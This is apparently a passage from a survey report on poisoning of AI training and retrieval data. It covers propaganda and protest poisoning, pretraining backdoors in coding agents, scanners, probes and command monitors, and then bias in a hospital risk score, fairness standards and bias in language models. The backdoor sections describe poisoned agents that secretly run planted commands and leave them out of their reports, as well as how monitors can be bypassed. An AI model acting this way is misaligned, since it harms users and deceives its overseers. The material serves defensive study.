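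Hashes and delayed snapshots protect a good original against later tampering, but they don't help against a false comment that was already on the page when the crawler first arrived, because there is no clean copy to compare it with.

### Propaganda and protest

States and protesters have both tried to get their own material into AI systems. Some developers respond by blocking sources by name. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe building a model for 34 European languages at the Latvian company Tilde. They removed websites on lists of known propaganda outlets but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the Russian text. So they sorted that text into 200 topics and deleted the ones about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects, which made up about 5 per cent of the Russian documents. This must have removed truthful writing on those subjects too.

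Blocklists alone are a limited filter. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages. A blocklist missed most of the pages that supported a Russian propaganda narrative, because many of them were on mainstream sites.

Audits of chatbots give very different figures for how often this material appears in answers. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6 per cent of their answers in Russian and 4.0 per cent of those in Latvian. The Global Disinformation Index, a research group, asked two models about subjects that mainstream news barely covers. Its report, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), found contested or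 false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 per cent of the answers. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, found much lower rates in a larger automated audit and attribute the earlier alarm to small sets of questions. When the models gave the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

The first two audits mainly concern retrieval, in which an assistant searches the web while it answers. A propaganda site can influence these answers the day it goes online, without changing the model's weights, and the developer can stop this by excluding the site from searches. None of the three audits shows that propaganda changed a model through its training data.

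The evidence on protesters is similar. Poison Fountain started in January 2026 with the stated aim to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", quoted in Landymore's *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (2026). Zhang and colleagues found that in the first half of the year, Common Crawl stored 14 documents from the service and 550 from two "tarpits", sites that trap crawlers in endless generated pages. They also searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a widely used training corpus, and found a single tarpit page from an earlier crawl. They did not train any models on this data. The clearest success on record involved search. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes how a Reddit group once got DuckDuckGo's AI summary to report falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

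## Poisoned coding agents: whether clean later training removes a backdoor

Poisoned data that gets past a developer's filters affects the finished model only if its effects survive post-training, which usually uses more carefully chosen data. If clean post-training reliably removed backdoors, poisoned web data would be a much smaller threat. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues tested whether it does so in coding agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. A backdoor can do more damage in a coding agent than in a chatbot, because a planted command could download and run any program the attacker chooses.

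The team pretrained models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poisoned documents linking a trigger to a planted command made up 0.1 per cent of the tokens. All later training used clean data. The team fine-tuned the models on about 144,000 examples of writing commands and answering general requests, used 9,369 pairs of answers to train them to prefer safe replies, and applied reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that a program could check. The team trained each poisoned model three times.

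They tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other was ordinary text that can appear in a user's own request. The table gives the average success rate for the ordinary-text trigger on 995 test requests.

| Weights | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning | Final model, single attempt |
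|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |

Every column except the last counts a request as a success if the planted command appears in at least one of 32 attempts. The team chose this measure because a working agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. For someone who makes a single request, the relevant figure is 50.9 per cent. If every request had that chance, at least one of 32 attempts would practically always succeed, so the 92.7 per cent figure implies that the backdoor almost never worked on a few of the requests.

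The rare string was much weaker. In the 4-billion-weight model, it succeeded on 10.5 per cent of requests with 32 attempts and on 1.8 per cent of single attempts.

Fine-tuning activated the backdoor by teaching the models the format of a conversation with a user. After pretraining, one of the three largest models produced the command for only 1.3 per cent of requests, but after fine-tuning all three did so for more than 83 per cent. A developer who tested only the base model could therefore have wrongly judged it safe.

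### Why ordinary tests missed it

Without the trigger, the finished models behaved normally. They never produced the planted command on a standard set of 300 command-line requests, and produced it in at most 0.06 per cent of samples on other requests without the trigger. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3 per cent for a clean model. After reinforcement learning, they got the first word of a command right 67.2 per cent of the time, compared with 64.6 per cent for the clean model.

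Safety benchmarks are no better at finding this kind of fault. *SilentCall* compared poisoned agents with clean ones on four tests of truthfulness, bias and refusal, and found no reliable difference, because ordinary questions don't trigger the backdoor.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) report a partial exception in *ToxScreen*. They built about 800 backdoored models, some of which scored up to 10 points higher or lower on a truthfulness benchmark than clean models with the same training. But a developer needs that clean model for comparison to notice the difference, and someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have one.

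### Why this backdoor lasted when planted opinions faded

This backdoor was strongest in the largest models, but the planted opinions that Graf and colleagues studied faded most in their larger models after tuning. The amount of poison probably doesn't explain the difference. At the 0.1 per cent rate, the largest model in the opinion experiment trained on about 52 million poisoned tokens, and each coding model on about 100 million.

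A more likely explanation is that clean examples rarely contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't remove the backdoor, whereas a balanced answer about any product may weaken a planted preference for one company. Hu and colleagues similarly suggest that post-training teaches the agent to use its tools but doesn't correct the false rule it learned earlier. They also suspect that larger models retain rare associations better. Neither experiment tested these explanations directly.

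The two teams also measured success differently, but that doesn't explain why the backdoor persisted. Even the largest model's single-attempt rate did not fall. It was 48.7 per cent after fine-tuning and 50.9 per cent at the end of training.

The design of the poisoned documents strongly affected the result. With another design, the largest models ended at 3.2 per cent instead of 92.7. If the team had tested only that design, it might have concluded that clean post-training works fairly well. The stage at which poison enters may matter too, since Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated a backdoor introduced early in fine-tuning by adding enough clean examples afterwards.

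The 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents* reported a result similar to the coding experiment's. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately fine-tuned backdoors into models and found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove them.

Much smaller amounts of poison had much smaller effects. The lowest rate at which the 4-billion-weight model still showed the backdoor was 0.0005 per cent, or about 500,000 tokens out of 100 billion, which is slightly more text than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment contained. At that rate, the model produced the planted command in only 0.07 per cent of single attempts. The documents in this experiment were shorter, and 250 of them did not lead a model of any size to produce the command. Each low-rate result comes from one training run, and the team attributes some of the variation to chance.

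The strongest results therefore apply to an attacker who can place about 100 million tokens in a corpus of this size. The models were also small and were fine-tuned on far fewer examples than the 2.25 million used for Olmo 3's reasoning model. More extensive post-training might remove more of the backdoor, but a developer can't assume that it will.

### Screening the training data

A developer who has the data can look for poison before training. Statistical filters compare how often words appear in a suspect dataset and in a trusted reference dataset, then remove examples with unusually frequent words. They need a good reference dataset and work best when the poison relies on odd or repeated wording. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) set one such filter to flag 5 per cent of the examples in a clean dataset. At that rate, a developer would lose about 2,600 good examples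 from a fine-tuning set of 52,000, which is probably an acceptable loss.

Other filters use activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes an input. Activation clustering groups examples with similar activations, because the poisoned ones may form their own group. The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which the activations vary most and removes examples that lie unusually far along it. Both methods need a trained network to produce the activations and enough similar poisoned examples to form a pattern.

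Developers can also ask a language model to read the examples and remove suspicious ones. Draganov and colleagues found that filtering with an AI judge and word statistics stopped standard poisoning attacks, but some poisoned data has passed data-level filters. They recommend combining these filters with records of where the data came from and audits of the trained model.

The poison in the coding experiment would be difficult to screen out because its documents read like ordinary technical prose, and the more successful trigger added no unusual string for a filter to detect. The team didn't test any filters on the documents.

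### Searching a model for hidden triggers

Someone who downloads an open-weight model without its training data can still check the weights for a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that does this. It needs the model's files and enough computing power to run the model, but no extra training or knowledge of what an attacker may have planted.

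The scanner first tries to make the model repeat parts of its training data. Models memorise some of this data, and Microsoft found that backdoored models tend to reproduce their poisoned examples especially often. Giving a model the special markers that normally structure a conversation can make it output fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then looks for strings that recur in the output and tests them as possible triggers.

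The search scores each string by how the model reacts to it. One sign of a trigger is in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input most influence the next token. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another rather than to the rest of the request. Another sign is a sudden drop in the variety of likely answers. A request for a poem normally has many possible continuations, but a trigger that forces one fixed reply leaves almost no alternatives. The search doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor.

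According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors, or 88 per cent, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six other models, whose backdoor made them write insecure code.

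Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13. Even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would matter on a site that hosts many models. If one in 1,000 were poisoned, the scanner would raise about 11 false alarms for each poisoned model it caught.

The method also depends on the model leaking something useful. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responded to a topic rather than a fixed string. The model generated 512 texts without being given a request. Only one related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. Microsoft says its scanner works best on backdoors with fixed responses and can't examine a closed model from outside.

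A defender can also search the vocabulary directly for the trigger. Hughes and colleagues assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. They added about 24,000 tokens, one at a time, to about 150 test requests and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. This takes about 3.6 million trials for each model and each position in the request where a token is added.

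The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test settings and in the top three in 17, but the researchers had put it on the list of candidates themselves. The test therefore shows how well a trigger stands out once someone tries it, and is weaker evidence about finding an unknown phrase of several words. Three automated searches that built candidates step by step never recovered the trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model drop its refusals even without a backdoor.

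Jailbreaks cause false leads in the vocabulary search too. In one model, a typical random token was followed by the unwanted behaviour 53 per cent of the time. In another, which labelled requests as safe or unsafe, 97 per cent of random tokens changed the label. A defender would learn that something was wrong with these models, but not whether anyone had planted a trigger. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of the false leads by measuring how strongly the model's usual refusal mechanism responded to each candidate, because planted triggers tended to suppress that mechanism more than jailbreaks did.

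Defenders can also try to expose a backdoor without its trigger by raising the model's temperature. A model gives each candidate token a probability proportional to *e*^(*z*/*T*), where *z* is the token's score and *T* is the temperature, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. *SilentCall* tested poisoned agents on ordinary requests at a temperature of 2. The agents produced the planted command in 2 to 4 per cent of samples, while clean agents never did so in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2 per cent, 200 independent samples would miss the command less than 2 per cent of the time. But the researchers knew which command to look for, and they haven't tested the method with other commands.

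### Detecting activation and removing the backdoor

A developer can monitor the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, while it works instead of looking for the trigger in advance. A linear probe does this by multiplying each activation by a fixed number and adding the results into a warning score. This requires access to the activations, so the customer of a closed model can't normally use a probe.

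*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose probes detected when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave. The researchers built the probes without using the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The probes had an AUROC above 99 per cent, meaning that a random input with the trigger would score higher than a random input without it more than 99 per cent of the time.

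AUROC measures how well the scores rank inputs, but the share of attacks an alarm would catch also depends on the score at which the developer sets it. Triggers may be so rare that even a small rate of false alarms would produce far more false warnings than real ones. The researchers tested models they had deliberately made into sleeper agents, and a backdoor from pretraining might leave a different pattern.

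After a suspicious test result, the developer can discard the model or try to repair it. Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which removes parts of the network. Cutting half of the attention components reduced the success rate of one type of backdoor from about 21 to 10 per cent, but the models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by about a quarter. Pruning did not work for a backdoor that made answers negative. Removing 90 per cent of the network raised that backdoor's success rate from 46 per cent to between 61 and 81 per cent and reduced the models' general knowledge scores to the level of guessing.

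Targeted latent adversarial training can help where ordinary safety training fails. It disturbs a model's activations to provoke unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave properly despite the disturbance. The developer has to know what kind of behaviour to suppress, but not what triggers it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the method improved backdoor removal in the models researchers tested. Developers still need a way to check that the backdoor has gone.

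### Datasets and checkpoints from other people

Many companies start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, and fine-tune it on datasets that others have published. An attacker can poison the checkpoint or the datasets without tampering with the original developer's web corpus. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that either kind of poisoning can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

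An attacker who has a model's checkpoint may be able to add a backdoor without training the model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that researchers turned a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small calculating units of a neural network. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, notes that the technique requires no retraining. Controlling the training data would therefore not prevent this attack.

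Microsoft also found that leading AI agents can spot such edits by inspecting the weights for anomalies. TechRadar's headline quotes the researchers' advice: *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*. This is sensible, though a suspicious line of code is much easier to read than a suspicious weight among billions.

The simplest check is to compare a checkpoint's hash with one the developer published somewhere the attacker doesn't control. As with datasets, this catches later tampering but not a backdoor that was there from the start.

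Hashes help less with converted models. Many people run versions that store each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. The conversion changes the file, so its hash no longer matches the original's. *SilentCall* points out that whoever makes such a version could add a backdoor and reach many users. A company can verify the original file and do the conversion itself.

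If the publisher is the attacker, the user needs another basis for comparison. The same team measured how far fine-tuning had moved the weights from the original base model. The poisoned models had moved 2.2 times as far as clean models at one size and about 1.5 times at another. This check requires the base model and a clean model trained with the same recipe, but a dishonest publisher could misstate the recipe. Comparisons at two sizes are also too few to establish an error rate. A site that distributes models could perhaps afford such an audit, but a hospital or a small software firm probably couldn't.

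Model files can also carry conventional malware that runs when someone opens them. Microsoft recommends checking the files with ordinary malware scanners, but these look for malicious code and won't find behaviour that exists only in the weights.

### Limiting what an agent can run

A backdoored coding agent does harm by getting a computer to run a command. A defender can block that command without knowing the trigger or the poison's source, and without access to the weights. Hu and colleagues consider blocking commands the most practical defence against their attack.

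A company can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the files and permissions the task requires. Without an internet connection, the agent can't download an attacker's program, and it can't steal passwords that aren't in the sandbox. The company can also keep an allow-list of permitted commands or require a person to approve risky ones. These restrictions make the agent less useful, since programmers often need to download software. Approval also depends on people paying attention, and *SilentCall* warns that users tend to switch to automatic approval after seeing many correct results.

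Users can't rely on the agent's account of its work. In the *SilentCall* experiments, poisoned agents ran a hidden command alongside the legitimate one on at least 99.6 per cent of requests containing the trigger. At normal settings, none of their replies mentioned it. The original model, shown the same command among its past actions, mentioned it in more than 90 per cent of replies. The poisoned agents had learned to omit the command because their training examples contained replies that omitted it.

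The team therefore built a monitor that checks each command before it runs. A small classifier with 66 million weights rates the command as safe, questionable or critical. The monitor sends critical commands to a larger language model, the judge, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies them. The monitor needs only the commands and the conversation, so anyone who runs an agent can use it, even with a closed model. The team tested several versions on 10,007 commands.

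| Monitor | Malicious commands caught | Legitimate commands wrongly flagged | Average delay per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 0.004 seconds |
| Classifier and a judge with 0.8 billion weights | 99.94% | 0.73% | 0.66 seconds |
| Classifier and a judge with 2 billion weights | 100% | 1.73% | 0.52 seconds |
| Classifier and GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model | 100% | 0.67% | 1.99 seconds |

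The classifier alone would interrupt a user's legitimate work about once every six commands. With the 2-billion-weight judge, which the team recommends, this falls to about once every 58. The smallest judge let through two malicious commands that the classifier had caught.

The perfect detection rates are limited evidence because the test used the same malicious command every time. The classifier had not seen that command in training, which is encouraging, but the result doesn't show how the monitor would handle varied or disguised commands. The legitimate commands were much more varied, so the false-alarm rates are better evidence.

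Checking commands also can't stop a backdoor that does its harm through the agent's ordinary work. A poisoned agent might write a program with a subtle security flaw, and saving that program would look like what the user asked for. Hu and colleagues tested only a fixed command, and regard it as an open question whether poisoned pretraining data could create an equally durable backdoor that tailors flaws to each program. To find such flaws, a company would have to review and test the code the agent writes.

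## A hospital risk score: how the choice of data and target produces bias

The best-known case of bias in medical software arose because a developer chose to predict the wrong quantity, not because anyone attacked the system. Health systems across the United States used the predictions to decide who should get extra care. The software took facts about a patient and returned a single risk score, so the source of its bias is easier to trace than it would be in a language model.

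### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

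The team had records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if they scored at or above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

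The program didn't use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict what each patient would cost the following year, and the health systems treated that cost as a measure of need. Its cost forecasts were fair to both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. All of them had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, as well as distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients. Because less money was spent on Black patients who were equally ill, even accurate cost forecasts understated how ill they were compared with White patients.

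The team measured the effect with a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Because the simulation relied on knowing how ill patients turned out to be, it measures the disparity, not what a better program could achieve.

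The team trained three new programs on the hospital's data to see what effect a different target would have. The table describes the patients each program placed in the top 3 per cent. Avoidable costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| What the program predicted | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses |
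|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected for the programme. The selected patients then accounted for less of the hospital's spending but more of the illness the programme was meant to treat.

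*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the study covered one algorithm at one medical centre. However, the developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patient records and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than White patients with the same scores. When the developer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell to 7,758, an 84 per cent reduction.

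### Where the bias came from

The remedy for such results depends on what is wrong with the data, which the common explanation, "biased data", does not specify. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's. She adds photographs of women, and it improves. Her colleague uses human ratings of earlier job candidates to train a program that predicts which candidates are suitable, and it rates few women as suitable. He adds more women to the data, but nothing changes because the new ratings are biased in the same way as the old ones.

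The smile detector's problem was that people were missing from its training data. This can happen in medicine too, since insurance claims don't include people without insurance. But missing data didn't cause the disparity in the hospital study, where the program predicted cost about equally well for both groups. More records of Black patients would only have made its predictions of their lower costs more precise.

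Bias can also come from how outcomes are recorded. An illness appears in the records only if someone diagnosed it. The Black patients in the study were sicker than the White patients and went to the emergency department nearly twice as often, but they made fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year compared with 4.9), so some of their illnesses may have gone undiagnosed. If so, a program that predicts diagnosed illnesses still underestimates their needs, although it is an improvement on one that predicts cost.

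The bias came mainly from using cost as the target. Cost was convenient because insurers record it for every patient. It also rises with illness and was the industry's standard choice.

The last source of bias is the way people use a system. Doctors could have corrected for the scores by enrolling sicker patients whom the system had ranked too low. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking at random from patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and the difference could be due to chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 per cent.

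*Augmentation or erosion?* argues that doctors cannot easily notice such a fault because they see one patient at a time. The paper describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that the program missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false.

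### Three definitions of equal treatment

A developer who wants to test for bias needs a standard of equal treatment, and there are several.

- **Equal selection rates:** the system selects the same share of each group.
- **Equal error rates:** it misses the same share of the ill patients in each group, and wrongly flags the same share of the healthy ones.
- **Calibration by group:** a given score means the same probability of illness in every group.

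Equal selection rates are the easiest standard to check, since they don't require knowing who was ill. But in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object that a system could meet this standard by choosing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another. The standard would also rule out a perfectly accurate system whenever one group really has more illness.

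Equal error rates and calibration both take illness into account, but they generally conflict when the groups have different rates of illness. In an invented example, a tool flags patients for extra care in two groups of 1,000. Half of group A is ill, compared with 30 per cent of group B.

| | Group A | Group B, calibrated | Group B, equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 500 | 300 | 300 |
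| Patients flagged | 500 | 250 | 340 |
| Flagged patients who are ill | 450 (90%) | 225 (90%) | 270 (79%) |
| Unflagged patients who are ill | 50 (10%) | 75 (10%) | 30 (5%) |
| Share of ill patients missed | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Share of healthy patients flagged | 10% | 3.6% | 10% |

In the middle column, a flagged person in group B has a 90 per cent chance of being ill, as in group A, but the tool misses a quarter of group B's ill patients. In the last column, it misses only a tenth of them, but a flag is less reliable for group B. Equal selection rates would conflict with both standards, because to flag 500 people in group B, the tool would have to flag at least 200 who are healthy.

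Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind this conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group that is ill, PPV the share of flagged patients who are ill, FNR the share of ill patients missed, and FPR the share of healthy patients flagged. Correct flags make up *p*(1 − FNR) of the group, and for each one there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags. Dividing the false flags by the healthy share of the group, 1 − *p*, gives

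FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For the middle column this is 0.3/0.7 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.75, or 0.036. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of *p*, their FPRs must differ unless the tool makes no false flags.

Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a program that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right, because 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of White defendants in the data reoffended, and with that difference, equally reliable ratings had to produce unequal error rates.

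Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. A score can be calibrated and have balanced errors across groups only if the outcome is equally common in each group or the prediction is perfect. It can nearly meet both standards only if the data are close to one of those two cases.

Developers therefore have to choose based on the system's purpose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI (2026)* suggests equal rates of missed cases for a screening test that leads to a second look, and calibration for a score that a doctor reads. Developers can sometimes combine the two. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior (2026)* cites work on keeping the scores calibrated while setting the yes-or-no decisions to equalise errors. The decisions would still be less reliable for one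 group, as in the last column of the table.

None of these standards helps if the developer tests against the wrong outcome. The hospital's program was well calibrated for cost, so it would have passed a test that used cost as the outcome.

### What developers can do, and what it costs

The easiest control is documentation that states where the data came from, whom they leave out and what the system predicts. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes the question of whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. An honest answer might have exposed the problem with using cost as the target before anyone trained a program. Documentation takes staff time, though, and doesn't change the system by itself.

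Testing by subgroup can reveal a disparity that nobody suspected. It requires records of patients' race, sex or other characteristics, which some developers don't have, and enough patients in each group to separate a real difference from chance. It also requires a second measure of the outcome, such as laboratory results. The sample need not be large. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a method called AEquity identified the least biased target in the health-cost case from 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available data.

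Reweighting makes some training examples count more than others. Suppose two groups have equal numbers of records, and 20 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other are labelled as needing care, or 30 per cent overall. Counting each record with that label 1.5 times in the first group and 0.75 times in the second, and adjusting the remaining records to match, makes both rates 30 per cent. This takes little work for a developer who controls the training. But it assumes that the two groups should have equal rates, whereas the Black patients in the hospital study were sicker on average, with 1.9 chronic illnesses compared with 1.2.

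A developer can also penalise differences between groups during training. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) tested this on several medical databases in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*. Penalising differences in the distribution of predictions worsened nearly every measure of performance within the groups, so the patients it was meant to help could also get poorer predictions.

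With separate thresholds, the deployer leaves the trained program unchanged and uses a different cutoff score for each group. Hardt and colleagues show how to choose the cutoffs so that error rates match. The deployer must know each patient's group when it makes the decision, and it must treat some people with the same score differently because of their group, which the law prohibits in some settings. At the hospital, a lower cutoff for Black patients would have admitted more of them, but the program would still have ranked them by expected cost, putting patients with higher expected costs ahead of sicker ones.

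Thresholds can also widen the gap in selection rates between groups. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested them in eight evaluations, including one on health care. The thresholds narrowed the gap in 9 of 14 cases where it had been above 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of 4 cases where it had been below 5. In the five large-gap cases where they had failed, the thresholds narrowed the gap when Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the thresholds on data the program hadn't trained on.

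Changing the target deals with the cause of the bias directly, and in the hospital study it worked without any special fairness technique. But the resulting program was worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a health system that wants to save money. The change also requires someone with medical knowledge to define illness using the available records.

### Language models and patients' pain

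A general-purpose language model learns from text about how doctors have treated patients, though it has no single medical target like cost. In the United States, Black patients have received less pain relief than White patients, and a model could learn to repeat that pattern.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models on 56 written cases. They varied only the patient's race and sex, either stated or implied by a name, and compared each answer with the one for a White man. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their main study showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. Pain ratings differed by at most one point on a ten-point scale, which was too small to matter.

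The evidence on opioids is weaker. A smaller study of four models couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended strong opioids. The larger study also included only smaller, cheaper models from the main commercial developers. The choice of model made a much bigger difference than the patient's race or sex. Depending on the model and its settings, the White male patient got the high opioid dose in 6 to 93 per cent of responses.

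*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning (2026)* reports stable sex biases that differ between models. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that Qwen's responses suggested women needed less pain medication. The systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* describes bias as pervasive.

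Some of the disagreement may come from random variation. Language models can change their answers when someone repeats the same request. Young and Matthews cite a test in which a clinical agent gave different answers in 8.7 per cent of repeated pairs, rising to 17.9 per cent for decisions about controlled drugs. If changing a patient's sex altered 15 per cent of decisions about controlled drugs, that alone wouldn't show bias. An auditor has to measure this background rate first, then check whether the changes consistently favour one group.

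The choice of which groups to test for bias also matters. Young and Matthews describe an audit of emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Models made harmful changes to a patient's priority when the notes mentioned homelessness, substance use or psychiatric history, but not when they mentioned race, so a developer who tested only for race would have missed the problem.

Bias may also appear in the wording of an answer. *Beyond Accuracy (2026)* warns that a model can keep the same recommendation but add assumptions about a patient's lifestyle, sensitivity to pain or willingness to take medicine. Those assumptions could influence the next doctor who reads the notes. Young and Matthews stored the models' explanations but didn't analyse them, so their test could not have detected this kind of bias.

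## Dialect prejudice: what preference tuning changes in a biased model

Young and Matthews signalled a patient's race with a label or a name when they tested models for bias in pain treatment. A patient's way of writing can also signal race, and language models react to that signal even when nobody has mentioned race.

Language models learn dialect prejudice in pretraining. More than 30 million people speak African American English, which has its own consistent grammar. To predict the next token of a tweet in this dialect, a model has to recognise the dialect, because the likely spellings and verb forms differ from those of standard American English. The model also learns which words often appear near text in the dialect. If web pages often imitate it to mock its speakers, words like "lazy" become more probable after it, even if no page states the stereotype outright. *AI generates covertly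 racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) gives this kind of mockery as an example of how prejudice gets into training data.

### The same message in two dialects

The researchers adapted the matched guise technique from linguistics, in which listeners hear the same message in two dialects and rate the speaker. They gave models 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard English. They also used tweets that differed in content, since people who speak different dialects often write about different things, and the results were similar. They tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

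A typical prompt read "a person who says", then the tweet, then "tends to be". The researchers measured the probability the model gave to each of a list of adjectives as the next word. For an adjective *x* and *n* pairs of tweets, the association score is

*q*(*x*) = (1/*n*) × Σ log [*P*(*x* after the African American English tweet) / *P*(*x* after the standard English tweet)]

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.002 after the African American English version and 0.001 after the other, the log ratio for that pair is log 2, or about 0.69. A positive average across pairs means the model links the word more strongly with African American English.

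The adjectives came from surveys that had asked Americans about ethnic stereotypes since 1933. The models' associations with the dialect most closely matched the 1933 answers. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that a general bias against dialects or errors couldn't explain the results.

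The researchers then had the models match speakers to jobs. The jobs the models linked least with African American English, such as professor, psychologist and economist, mostly require a degree. Those they linked most with it included cook, soldier and guard. In simulated trials, the only evidence was a tweet presented as the defendant's statement. The models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who used standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7 per cent of defendants who used African American English and 22.8 per cent of those who used standard English.

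### What preference tuning changed

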